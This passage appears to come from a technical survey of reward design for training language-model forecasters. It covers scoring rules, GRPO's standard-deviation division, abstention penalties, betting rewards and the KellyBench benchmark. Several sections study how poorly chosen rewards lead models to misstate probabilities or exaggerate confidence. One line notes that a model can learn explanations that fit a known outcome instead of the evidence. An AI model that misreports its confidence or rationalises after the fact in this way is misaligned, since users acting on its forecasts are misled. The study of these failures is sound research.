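An agent that does its own research can fall short in two ways, and Ye and colleagues prove that under a proper score the two shortfalls add up. The information gap is the loss from not finding evidence that was available. The reporting gap is the loss from stating something other than what the evidence supports. For a yes/no question and the ordinary Brier score, the average loss compared with an ideal forecaster is

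$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-q^H)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(q^H-p)^2\big],$$

where $q$ is the probability given everything in the archive, $q^H$ the probability given what the agent found, and $p$ the forecast. The proof assumes that no information about the outcome leaks in from elsewhere.

In the river town, suppose the archive shows whether a day's risk is 30% or 2%, but the agent's searches never find this. Its evidence supports only the base rate of 16%, but it overconfidently states 5%. The information gap is $0.14^2$, or 0.020, and the reporting gap is $0.11^2$, or 0.012. Adding both to the informed forecaster's Brier score of 0.115 gives 0.147, the score of a forecaster who says 5% every day. A better scoring rule or a later correction of the probabilities could close only the reporting gap.

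To see which gap training had closed, the researchers saved the articles found by the original and trained models and gave them to several models without search tools. The trained model's articles improved every model's Brier score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the original. More than half of this advantage, 0.035, remained when the models were given only the question. Training therefore mostly taught this agent how to state probabilities, and much of that did not depend on the evidence. Xu and colleagues warn that RL can get credit for correcting a distortion that a simpler calibration method could fix, which may account for some of the gain here.

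The information gap may also explain a weak result for a rival method. Ye and colleagues trained the same base model with the OpenForecaster reward of Chandak and colleagues, on questions that came with fixed articles. At test time the model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before training, and its Forecast-Dojo Brier score worsened to 0.765. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the OpenForecaster method, which gives only one answer and its confidence in that answer, so the researchers had to divide the remaining probability equally among the other outcomes.

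### Sharpening, flattening and shifting

With many outcomes, the division has a less predictable effect. Ye and colleagues show that, for a large group of forecasts based on the same evidence, the update favors

$$\tilde q_k\propto\frac{q_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the forecasts' scores if outcome $k$ happens and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The honest forecast remains the best one only if all the $\sigma_k$ are equal.

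If the likelier outcomes have the smaller standard deviations, dividing by them sharpens the forecast. Otherwise it may flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another. Suppose three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The favored forecast is then 33%, 40% and 27%, which puts the second candidate ahead of the first. Flattening can happen on yes/no questions too. If a model's forecasts start around 60% for an event with a 30% chance, the formula for two outcomes gives a best report of 39%. The flattening lasts only until the forecasts fall below 50%, after which they are pushed towards zero.

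The theorem describes the direction of a single update. It doesn't show where training will end, because the weights change with every step. Real agents in the same group also usually find different articles. Ye and colleagues therefore trained agents with the Brier score and the log score, each with and without the division. The table shows the results on Forecast-Dojo after 39 steps.

| | Brier reward, with division | Brier reward, without | Log reward, with division | Log reward, without |
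|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 0.779 | 0.687 |
| Log score | −2.005 | −1.515 | −2.127 | −1.542 |
| Unusable forecasts, of 3,188 | 121 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

With the division, both runs ended with worse Brier scores than the untrained model's 0.731. The run with the log reward scored about as badly as a forecast that gives every outcome the same probability. Unusable forecasts, which received the worst possible score, account for roughly half of the difference between the two Brier runs and none of the difference between the log runs.

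Among usable forecasts, the division made no significant difference to accuracy. It mainly harmed calibration, with little loss in the ability to separate likely outcomes from unlikely ones. In these runs, as in the yes/no experiments, the forecasts were overconfident. The overconfidence grew as training went on, so longer training would not have fixed it.

### Football and the noise in a single result

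Removing the division makes the average update point in the right direction, but individual updates still depend on luck. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) studied this problem in American football. At each play, a model stated the probability that the team with the ball would win the game. The researchers used the betting market as the benchmark.

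In one paper's experiments, calibration got worse when forecasts were rewarded with the Brier score on the actual result. The paper attributes this to two problems. A single outcome is noisy and pulls forecasts towards whichever result occurred. Every play in a game also shares the same result, so hundreds of plays from a few games contain much less information than they seem to.

Training can also damage the written reasoning. The update reinforces all the text that led to a well-scored number, whether or not the argument was good. Singh and colleagues found that training made the reasoning incoherent. Xu and colleagues describe a related danger, in which a model learns to write explanations that fit the known outcome instead of drawing conclusions from the evidence available at the time. Turtel and colleagues saw gibberish in their Polymarket model's reasoning even after they had removed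 the division, so removing it does not prevent this damage.

To reduce the noise, Singh and colleagues replaced the result of the game with the share of past teams in a similar situation that went on to win. This substitution is legitimate for the Brier score. If the forecast is $p$ and the true rate is $q$, the expected reward is $-(p-q)^2$ plus a term that the forecast cannot affect, so rewarding closeness to $q$ favors the same forecast as rewarding the outcome, without the luck. The past share only estimates $q$, but for an event with a 30% chance, the average of 100 independent results typically misses the true probability by about 0.05, while a single result misses it by 0.46.

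A fixed target also removes the problem caused by dividing scores by their standard deviation on each question. Each group of forecasts then has only one possible set of scores, so the division changes the size of the update but not which forecast is best.

To protect the reasoning, the researchers either had the model state a probability directly or used a gradient mask, which lets training change how the model states its forecast but not how it reasons. With direct prediction, a 7-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading general model. With the mask, the model's forecasts still followed from its reasoning.

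These gains are less impressive because a simple table of past win rates achieved the same Brier score as the trained model, as did the leading model without any training for the task. The average in the reward was already a good forecast, and the model learned to reproduce it. The market's forecasts were still slightly better, which the researchers attribute to live information about the game. A reward based on similar past situations cannot teach a model to use such information, because the same probability earns the highest reward whether or not the quarterback has just been injured.

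A mask on everything except the final probability prevents training from damaging the reasoning, but also from improving it. AlphaBet's updates changed how the model reasoned and searched, and other models then forecast better from the articles it found. Such a mask would have made those improvements impossible.

### Bias and luck

Dividing by the standard deviation is an engineering fault. The evidence for this is strong: leaving out the division restored calibration in a simple table, a 4-billion-parameter model and a 106-billion-parameter agent, and the theory explains why. Both Turtel and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues had already left it out in their forecasting work. Developers may still want the division for other tasks. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, found that it helped a small model learn to recommend films from Reddit threads.

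Noise is the main problem in another example from the same study, where different Reddit users suggest different films and the usual method rewards a model's list against one user's suggestions at a time. The choice of user accounted for 85% of the variation in the advantages. Li and colleagues prove that averaging over the users reduces the variance of the update without changing its expected value, as long as the rewards are not rescaled group by group. Their method, which credits a film if any user suggested it, reached the usual method's final score in 25% to 53% as many training steps. Noise of this kind makes learning slower and more expensive, but unlike the division, it does not pull the model towards a wrong answer.

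Single outcomes can therefore be enough if there are many of them. Bereket and Leskovec's artificial data had about 500 questions per category, and every method without the division recovered the true rates almost exactly. AlphaBet also improved on real events, with only 1,028 outcomes. Singh and colleagues' failure with single outcomes seems to be due more to the conditions of their experiment than to a general barrier.

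The two problems are easy to confuse when both are present. Levy blamed noise for the poor results of training on randomly drawn answers to mathematics problems, but those runs kept the division, so the algorithm may have caused some of the harm. For a problem whose answer is 40, the formula for two outcomes shifts the best report from 40% to about 31%. The division is a poor explanation for why Levy's forecasting models collapsed to 50%, because it normally pushes forecasts away from 50%.

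After these fixes, the remaining problem is a shortage of outcomes. By a rough calculation, it takes about 340 independent events to tell a true rate of 30% from one of 25%, about 800 to tell 2% from 1%, and about 8,000 to tell 0.2% from 0.1%. Asking about one event on several dates does not help much, since all the forecasts share one outcome. The shortage matters most for rare disasters, such as the dam failure in the river town, where barriers are worth their cost only if the risk is above 1%. Better training algorithms cannot supply the missing outcomes, so a developer has to collect more or use other information, such as market prices, frequencies in similar past cases, or the reference forecasts that Mantic used.

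## Which decisions each scoring rule gives weight to

A town with a 10% threshold puts up the barriers whether its forecaster says 30% or 60%, but the difference between 8% and 12% changes its decision. The Brier and log scores penalize both errors that change the decision and errors that don't, in different proportions. One can write any proper scoring rule as a weighted average of the losses of users with different thresholds, and the weights show which users' decisions count most.

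### A score as an average over users

A user with threshold $t$ acts when the forecast is above $t$. In the cost–loss model, $t=C/L$. A false alarm wastes $C$. A miss costs $L-C$ more than necessary, because a user with perfect foresight would still have paid $C$ for protection. Dividing by $L$ gives a charge of $t$ for a false alarm and $1-t$ for a miss. In the river town these are 0.1 and 0.9.

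Now suppose many users receive the same forecast $p$, and their thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the event does not happen, every user with a threshold below $p$ has acted on a false alarm. If it does happen, every user with a threshold above $p$ has missed it. The average charges are

$$\int_0^p t\,dt=\frac{p^2}{2},\qquad \int_p^1(1-t)\,dt=\frac{(1-p)^2}{2}.$$

Doubling them gives $p^2$ and $(1-p)^2$, the Brier scores for the two outcomes. Murphy described this link between the Brier score and the value of forecasts in 1966.

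Other proper scores come from giving some thresholds more weight than others. With a weight function $w(t)$, the penalty is

$$\int_p^1(1-t)\,w(t)\,dt \ \text{ if the event happens},\qquad \int_0^p t\,w(t)\,dt \ \text{ if it does not}.$$

The statistician Mark Schervish published a general version of this representation in 1989. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, use it to describe proper scoring rules as mixtures of simple decision losses, and introduce a family of rules whose weights follow the beta distribution:

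$$w_{\text{Brier}}=2,\qquad w_{\log}=\frac{1}{t(1-t)},\qquad w_{\alpha,\beta}=\frac{t^{\alpha-1}(1-t)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

The constant $B(\alpha,\beta)$ makes the beta weights add up to 1. For the log score, the first integral becomes $\int_p^1 dt/t=-\ln p$, as it should. The hit rate on yes/no questions puts all its weight on a threshold of 50%.

The representation also shows how a misstated probability harms users. If the true probability is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, only users whose threshold $t$ lies between $p$ and $q$ make the wrong decision, and each loses $|q-t|$ on average. With the Brier weight, these losses add up to $(p-q)^2$, the penalty derived earlier. A rule is strictly proper when it gives some weight to every part of the scale, because any misstatement then causes losses for users to whom the rule gives weight.

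### What the rules mean for a 10% threshold

Suppose the river town's forecaster says 20% on a day when the risk is 30%. The town still puts up its barriers, as it should, and loses nothing by the error. If the forecaster says 12% on a day when the risk is 2%, the town pays 10 for barriers to avoid an expected loss of 2, wasting 8. Yet each error adds the same 0.01 to the expected Brier score.

The log score does better here, penalizing the harmless error by 0.028 and the costly one by 0.070. A rule called Beta(2,8), whose weight peaks at a threshold of 12.5%, penalizes the costly error only 22% more than the harmless one. Its weight is spread broadly over low thresholds, so it also gives weight to decisions by users with thresholds between 20% and 30%.

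The next table shows how five rules divide their weight. The figures follow from the formulas, and they cover thresholds from 0.1% to 99.9% because the log score's total weight is otherwise infinite. (The spherical score is another strictly proper rule, with weight $[t^2+(1-t)^2]^{-3/2}$.)

| Share of weight on thresholds of | 0.5–2% | 5–20% | 40–60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1.5% | 15% | 20% |
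| Log | 10% | 11% | 6% |
| Spherical | 0.8% | 11% | 28% |
| Beta(2,8) | 1.2% | 49% | 7% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0% | 0.4% | 57% |

Beta(2,8) seems to suit the river town, but it would be a poor choice if the town were below a dam and protection were worthwhile above a probability of 1%. It gives thresholds near 1% even less weight than the Brier score does, while the log score gives them far more. Knowing that a user cares about "low probabilities" is therefore not enough to choose a scoring rule.

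### A penalty for wrong answers

The same reasoning applies to a model that can either answer a question or say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues proposed giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. If the answer is right with probability $p$, answering earns

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is positive only when $p>t$. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 75% to 3 points and 90% to 9 points.

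Multiplying these rewards by $1-t$ gives $1-t$ for a right answer and $-t$ for a wrong one. These are the same stakes as in the cost–loss model, with "rely on the answer" in place of "put up the barriers". If a model states confidence $c$, users with thresholds below $c$ rely on its answer. Averaging their results with weight $2(1-t)$ gives

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-c)^2 \ \text{ if right},\qquad -\int_0^c 2t\,dt=-c^2 \ \text{ if wrong},$$

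which is exactly the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues prove that other non-negative weights also produce rewards that a model cannot game by giving up.

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) instead gives every threshold equal weight without rescaling. Its Behavioral Alignment Score is $c$ for a right answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, the same formulas as the Brier-log hybrid discussed earlier. Both averages weight thresholds evenly, but they measure the stakes in different units. In BAS, a right answer is worth 1 point to every user, so a user who demands 99% confidence loses 99 points from an error. In cost–loss terms, that user counts 50 times as much as one with a 50% threshold, which is why the hybrid penalizes overconfidence so heavily. The threshold representation also gives the Brier and log scores a basis in decision theory, although the paper lists this as something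 that BAS has and they lack.

A user who never relies on a model gets a BAS of zero. All twelve models in the paper's benchmark scored below zero on SimpleQA, so users with this mix of thresholds would have been better off ignoring their answers. On competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got 11.7% right and scored −5.06, about what it would have scored by claiming 99.9% confidence in every answer.

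### Training a model to respect a threshold

A developer could train on the $t/(1-t)$ penalty, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a fixed penalty suits only one threshold $t$. Users who weigh errors differently generally need a retrained model or a different one. The developer could instead vary the penalty during training and state it in the prompt.

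In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. For each math training problem, they drew a threshold at random, gave it to the model and applied the matching penalty. The model hardly adjusted to the threshold. It refused too often even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty, and it still gave wrong answers at a threshold of 100%.

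*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports a similar result. Changing the stated penalty altered its model's behavior much less than training a separate model for each penalty did. On one logic puzzle, training with a 1-point penalty cut wrong answers from 48.4% of attempts to 7.8% and raised abstentions from 0% to 70.3%. By subtraction, right answers fell from about 52% to 22%. The score at this penalty still improved, because right answers minus wrong answers rose from about 3% of attempts to 14%.

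Wu, Liu and colleagues then had the model state a confidence and left the threshold out of training. A program compared the confidence with whatever threshold a user chose. One version used the evenly weighted reward, which is the same as RLCR's, and another used a log-type reward, with weight $1/[t(1-t)]$, to emphasize very low and very high thresholds. They also tried taking the confidence from PPO's second model, which already learns to predict whether an answer will earn the reward.

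The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The calibration error is a smoothed version of the expected calibration error (ECE). The last column gives the logarithm of how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when the model may abstain, over the whole range of thresholds.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC | Brier score | Gain from abstaining |
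|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 0.599 | 0.084 |
| Correctness reward | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.518 | 0.101 |
| RLCR reward | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 0.161 | 0.802 |
| Log-type reward | 36.4% | 0.174 | 0.854 | 0.179 | 1.097 |
| PPO's second model | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 | 0.141 | 1.202 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 0.208 | 0.207 |

The model trained with the RLCR reward learned to distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. Stating 39.5% for every answer would have given it a Brier score of 0.239, much worse than the 0.161 it achieved. GPT-5 solved far more problems, but its confidence was barely more useful than stating 68% every time, which would have scored 0.218.

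The log-type reward produced the larger gain from abstaining, here and on two easier sets of competition problems, while the RLCR reward gave the higher AUC. This fits the extra weight that the log-type reward gives to demanding users. But the researchers trained the log-type version with GRPO and the RLCR version with PPO, so the training algorithm may explain some of the difference.

In another version, the model stated a confidence for each step of its solution, and training used either the product or the minimum of these as the overall confidence. The model trained with the minimum was better at identifying faulty steps, with an AUC of 0.788, compared with 0.741 for the product and 0.617 for the original model.

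The evidence is mixed for the researchers' claim that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects. On SimpleQA, mathematics training with the RLCR reward raised AUC from 0.561 to 0.704 and cut the calibration error from 0.821 to 0.459. But the model answered only 5.8% of these questions correctly, so an error of 0.459 means its average confidence was roughly 50%. Its Brier score was 0.341, whereas a constant confidence of 5.8% would have scored 0.055. The confidence from PPO's second model, the best calibrated on mathematics, transferred less well.

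### Five proper rules, one model

The August 2026 study by Turtel and colleagues is the most direct comparison of scoring rules as forecasting rewards. They trained gpt-oss-120b, the OpenAI model that Mantic also used, with each of the five rules in the table of weights above. They kept everything else the same, including the 200 training steps, the 32 questions per step and the eight sampled forecasts per question. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which avoids the distortion described in the previous section.

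The questions came from news between July 2024 and January 2026 and asked about events 7 to 90 days ahead in politics, business, science and sports. The training set had 7,076 questions and the test set had 965, and 28.5% of the test events happened. Each model read summaries of earlier news and made five forecasts per test question. The results pool all 4,825 forecasts.

| Reward used in training | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score | ECE | AUC | Average length in tokens |
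|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | −0.559 | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | −0.513 | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score by a statistically significant margin. Always stating the base rate of 28.5% would have scored 0.204. The original model already did better than that, and training roughly doubled the difference.

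Beta(8,8) did worst, probably because it hardly distinguishes between low forecasts. If a model forecasts 15% instead of 5% and the event does not happen, the Brier penalty rises by 0.02 and the Beta(8,8) penalty by less than 0.0001. Most of the events were unlikely, so this reward provided little guidance on most questions. The model trained with it was the worst of the five trained models even when scored by Beta(8,8).

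The researchers also used a statistical model to divide each improvement into parts due to bias, information and noise. Bias is a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is the part of a forecast's variation that tracks what happens, and noise is the rest. The figures are percentages of the original model's estimated Brier score, and a positive number is an improvement.

| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
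|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 8.1 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 5.8 |

Lower bias accounts for more than half of the total under every rule. The trained models gave low probabilities more often than the original model did, and a simple correction of the original's forecasts might have achieved part of that without RL.

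The log-trained and Brier-trained models reached almost the same total score with different amounts of noise and information, and this difference could matter to a user. Low noise is more useful to someone who asks once and acts on the answer than to someone who can ask several times, because averaging forecasts reduces noise but cannot add missing information. When the researchers took the median of five forecasts, the Brier-trained model improved more, from 0.165 to 0.161, and overtook the log-trained model even on the log score.

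These results come from one training run per rule, on one base model and one set of questions. The models also wrote answers of very different lengths, so they used different amounts of computation. When the researchers trained three more models with each of the log and Brier rewards, the Brier-trained models' lead in AUC disappeared, and both groups averaged 0.740. Brier scores ranged from 0.164 to 0.167 among the log-trained models and from 0.164 to 0.168 among the Brier-trained ones. Those ranges are at least as wide as the range across the four best rules in the main comparison, so the ranking of those four is unreliable. The difference between more information and less noise persisted, so it is the better-supported finding.

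### Whether weighting low thresholds helped

Turtel and colleagues did not measure losses at any single threshold, including 10%, so their study cannot show whether Beta(2,8) training would help the river town. They do report every model's score under the Beta(2,8) rule. That score is the average loss, as a share of the damage they face, for a group of users about half of whom have thresholds between 5% and 20%.

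| Average loss under Beta(2,8) (lower is better) | One forecast | Five forecasts, pooled | Median of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.106 | 0.107 | 0.105 |
| Log | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.097 |
| Brier | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.096 |
| Spherical | 0.100 | 0.102 | 0.099 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.111 | 0.109 | 0.107 |

Training with Beta(2,8) gave the best result in only one of the three columns and came third in the pooled results, behind log and Brier. If a missed event costs 100, as in the river town, Beta(2,8) training saved these users about 0.6 per event compared with the original model, and log training saved about 0.7. There is no evidence here that matching the rule to the users' thresholds improved their decisions.

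Choosing a badly mismatched rule may have harmed low-threshold users. The Beta(8,8) model had a better Brier score than the original but gave these users worse results in all three columns. This is a single training run, and the paper does not test whether the difference is significant, but it is what we would expect from the weights.

### Forecasts for users nobody knows

A company that sells forecasts usually does not know its customers' thresholds. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that a forecaster can score well under one rule and still serve some customers badly. Suppose floods come on half of all days, and a forecaster who only ever says 0% or 100% is right 80% of the time, both on days with floods and on days without. Its Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But if a town with the river town's costs followed this forecaster,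 its costs would average 15 a day, with 5 for barriers and 10 for missed floods. If the forecast were always 50%, the town would put up barriers every day, at a cost of 10 a day.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for every bounded proper score, there is a forecaster that scores as well as the base rate and a user who would do better with the base rate than with that forecaster. Good calibration limits the user's loss. If a user's payoffs lie between −1 and 1, following the forecasts can leave them worse off than knowing only the base rate by at most four times the total calibration error.

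The guarantee requires calibration at each exact probability, which the usual ECE is too coarse to check. A forecaster might say 2% whenever the risk is 8%, and 8% whenever it is 2%, with the two cases equally common. All the forecasts fall into one bin, where the average forecast and the frequency of events are both 5%, so the ECE is zero even though a user with a 5% threshold would make the wrong decision every time.

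Users don't need exact calibration. A forecaster who says 50.01% one day and 49.98% the next, never repeating a number, can have a very large calibration error without misleading anyone. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore define U-calibration error as the largest loss that any user with bounded payoffs could suffer compared with acting on the base rate. Checking only users with a single threshold each, the same components that make up the scoring rules, is enough to find this error within a factor of two. They also give a forecasting method whose total U-calibration error over $T$ forecasts grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, even if an adversary picks the outcomes in advance, which no method can guarantee for ordinary calibration error.

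Calibration becomes much harder when there are many possible outcomes, because the data needed to check every combination of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by protecting only users who choose among a limited number of actions. It proposes decision calibration, which requires that the loss a user calculates from the forecasts matches, on average, the loss they actually suffer. Users can then plan correctly for their losses, and none would do better by adopting the decision rule of another user in the protected group.

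Users who make a yes/no decision at a 10% threshold need forecasts to match the frequency of events only on average, both among forecasts above 10% and among those below it. Calibrating the confidence in a model's top answer, which is the goal of RLCR, protects only users who choose between accepting that answer and saying "I don't know".

Zhao and colleagues achieve decision calibration by correcting the forecasts of a trained model. Their algorithm looks for the division of forecasts among actions that has the largest average errors, shifts each group of forecasts to remove its error, and repeats. They tested it on a classifier of skin lesions with seven categories, using 500 randomly generated sets of losses for users with three possible actions. The correction brought expected losses closer to actual losses but reduced actual losses only slightly. It helped less on image recognition with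 up to 1,000 categories. The search is difficult, and Zhao and colleagues approximate it. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even for users with two actions.

Both guarantees concern averages over many forecasts, and neither requires discrimination, so even the river town's base-rate forecaster satisfies them perfectly.

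## Rewarding the value of the decision itself

A developer who knows how a user will act on a forecast can base the model's reward on the result of that action instead of a scoring rule. For the river town, the reward would be minus the day's cost. If the forecast is above 10%, the town puts up its barriers and the reward is −10. Otherwise, the reward is 0 on a dry day and −100 on a flood day.

### One user, one threshold

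Forecasts of 11% and 99% both earn −10 whether or not it floods, because both forecasts lead the town to pay for barriers. When the risk is 30%, an honest forecast has the best possible expected reward, −10, but so does every other forecast above 10%. The reward is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

Suppose a model answers the flood question four times on a day when the chance of a flood is 30%, and its answers are 5%, 20%, 30% and 60%. After subtracting the group average, the 5% answer has an advantage of −67.5 if the river floods and +7.5 if it doesn't. The other three each get +22.5 if it floods and −2.5 if it doesn't. Over many such days, the 5% answer averages −15 and the others +5 each, so training removes forecasts below 10% but rewards 20% and 60% equally. Once all four answers are above 10%, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that day.

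The final forecasts then depend on the starting model and on luck. Training might produce a model that forecasts 11% on the 30% days and 9% on the 2% days. The river town would pay 6 a day, the same as with the informed forecaster. But a neighboring town whose barriers cost 20 would never put them up and pay 16 a day, compared with 11 if it had the true probabilities. A town whose barriers cost 5 would put them up every day and pay 5 instead of 3.5. The river town would have the same problem if its own costs changed.

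Adding a strictly proper score solves this in theory. If the reward is minus the sum of the town's cost and the Brier score, only the honest forecast maximizes the expected reward, because any other forecast worsens the expected Brier score without lowering the town's expected cost. In practice, the Brier score may be too small to matter, because it only goes up to 1 while the town's costs go up to 100.

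### Counting floods ten times

Another tempting idea is to keep the Brier score and multiply it by the seriousness of what happened, so that a flood day counts ten times as much as a dry day. By the reweighting formula for GRPO's division, this multiplies the odds of a flood by ten. The best report on a 30% day becomes

$$\frac{10\times 0.3}{10\times 0.3+0.7}=81\%,$$

and on a 2% day it becomes 17%. Both are above the town's threshold. A town that takes these forecasts at face value puts up its barriers every day and pays 10, no better than with the base-rate forecaster. The seriousness of a flood now counts twice, once in the forecast and again in the 10% threshold. A town that knew about the weighting could correct for it by raising its threshold to 53%.

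If the developer fixes the weights before the outcome is known, the honest forecast still has the best expected score. For example, a forecast for a town below a dam might count ten times as much as one for an empty meadow, whether or not a flood occurs. This multiplies the town forecast's whole expected score by ten, so the same forecast remains the best. The weight only changes how much each question influences training. It can depend on anything known at the time except the forecast itself, because the model could then adjust its forecast to reduce its penalty.

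Courts and newspapers often judge forecasters only after a disaster, which weights forecasts by outcome. Sebastian Lerch and colleagues call the result the forecaster's dilemma. One of their examples in *Forecaster's Dilemma* is the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public, but the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

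They also simulated a quantity that was partly predictable and partly random. A perfect forecaster knew the predictable part, a second forecaster always stated the long-run average, and an "extremist" added 2.5 standard deviations to the perfect forecast.

| Lower is better | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, highest 5% of outcomes | Proper score weighted towards high values |
|---|---|---|---|
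| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.018 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 0.575 |

The extremist wins if only the highest outcomes are scored. The last column shows a remedy for forecasters who state a whole distribution. It adds up Brier scores for many yes/no questions of the form "will the value stay below $z$?", using only high values of $z$. The choice of questions doesn't depend on the outcome, so honest forecasts still get the best expected score. The dilemma is most serious when outcomes are hard to predict. With a strong enough signal, the perfect forecaster wins even if only extreme outcomes are scored.

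Researchers disagree about how much these weighted scores help in comparing forecasters. In Lerch and colleagues' simulations, tests using them were generally no better at identifying the superior forecast than tests using ordinary scores. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) replies that weighted scores are useful to someone who cares about only one range of outcomes, because a forecast can be good there and poor elsewhere. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) proposes splitting the score for single-number forecasts into parts for different ranges of outcomes.

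### Money as the reward

Suppose a program bets by the rule from the Polymarket study, buying one "yes" share if the model's forecast is above the market price and one "no" share if it is below. The model's reward is the profit. If a "yes" share in a flood costs 20 cents and the true risk is 30%, the share gains 10 cents on average, whether the model forecast 21% or 99%. This is the same kind of reward as in the river town example, with the market price as the threshold.

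The incentive gets worse if the program buys more shares when the model disagrees more with the market, for instance one share for each percentage point of difference. With price $m$, forecast $p$ and true probability $q$, the expected profit is proportional to $(p-m)(q-m)$. This is linear in $p$, so the most extreme forecast maximizes expected profit, as it does with the correctness reward.

A bettor who stakes a share of a limited bankroll has a reason not to exaggerate. J. L. Kelly showed in 1956 that maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth also maximizes its long-run growth rate. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, set out how this relates to forecasting scores. Suppose a bettor divides the whole bankroll among the possible outcomes in proportion to the forecast probabilities $p_k$, at fair prices $m_k$. If outcome $k$ happens, wealth is multiplied by $p_k/m_k$,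 so its logarithm changes by

$$\ln p_k-\ln m_k.$$

This is the forecast's log score minus the market's log score. The forecast cannot affect the second term, so rewarding log wealth favors the same honest probabilities as rewarding the log score. The expected growth is

$$\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{p_k}{m_k}=D(q\,\|\,m)-D(q\,\|\,p),\qquad D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

$D(q\,\|\,p)$ is the average log score a forecaster loses by stating $p$ when the truth is $q$. Log wealth grows on average only if, by this measure, the forecast is closer to the truth than the price is.

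The next table compares the three ways of betting when the price is 20 cents and the true risk is 30%.

| Forecast | One share: average profit | One share per point of difference: average profit | Kelly: average change in log wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0.10 | $0.50 | +0.022 |
| 30% | $0.10 | $1.00 | +0.028 |
| 40% | $0.10 | $2.00 | +0.007 |
| 60% | $0.10 | $4.00 | −0.156 |
| 99% | $0.10 | $7.90 | −2.588 |

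A bettor who forecasts 60% is right that the market price is too low but bets so much that the bankroll typically shrinks by about 14% with each bet.

Betting with single shares also becomes strictly proper if the program draws the price at random between $0 and $1 and reveals it only after the model has answered. The average profit is then exactly 0.5 minus the Brier score. Real market prices do not have this effect, because they carry information about the outcome.

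The match between log wealth and the log score depends on fair prices. Bookmakers add a margin, about 5.3% in the KellyBench data. For an event with two equally likely outcomes, a bet that pays $1 would then cost about 53 cents on either side. A forecaster whose probability is between about 47% and 53% would place no bet and earn nothing, so every forecast in that range would get the same reward.

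### KellyBench

Grady and colleagues, of the AI company General Reasoning, built KellyBench to test whether AI agents can make money this way. An agent receives a bankroll and decades of football data, and works through the 2023–24 English Premier League season one matchday at a time. It writes its own statistical models, compares them with bookmakers' odds, and bets on match results or the number of goals. Its reward after each matchday is the change in the logarithm of its bankroll.

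Five models each played the season five times. The log-loss column shows how much worse each model's probabilities were than the market's on the bets that model placed.

| | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Log loss minus market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | +0.054 |
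| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | +0.080 |

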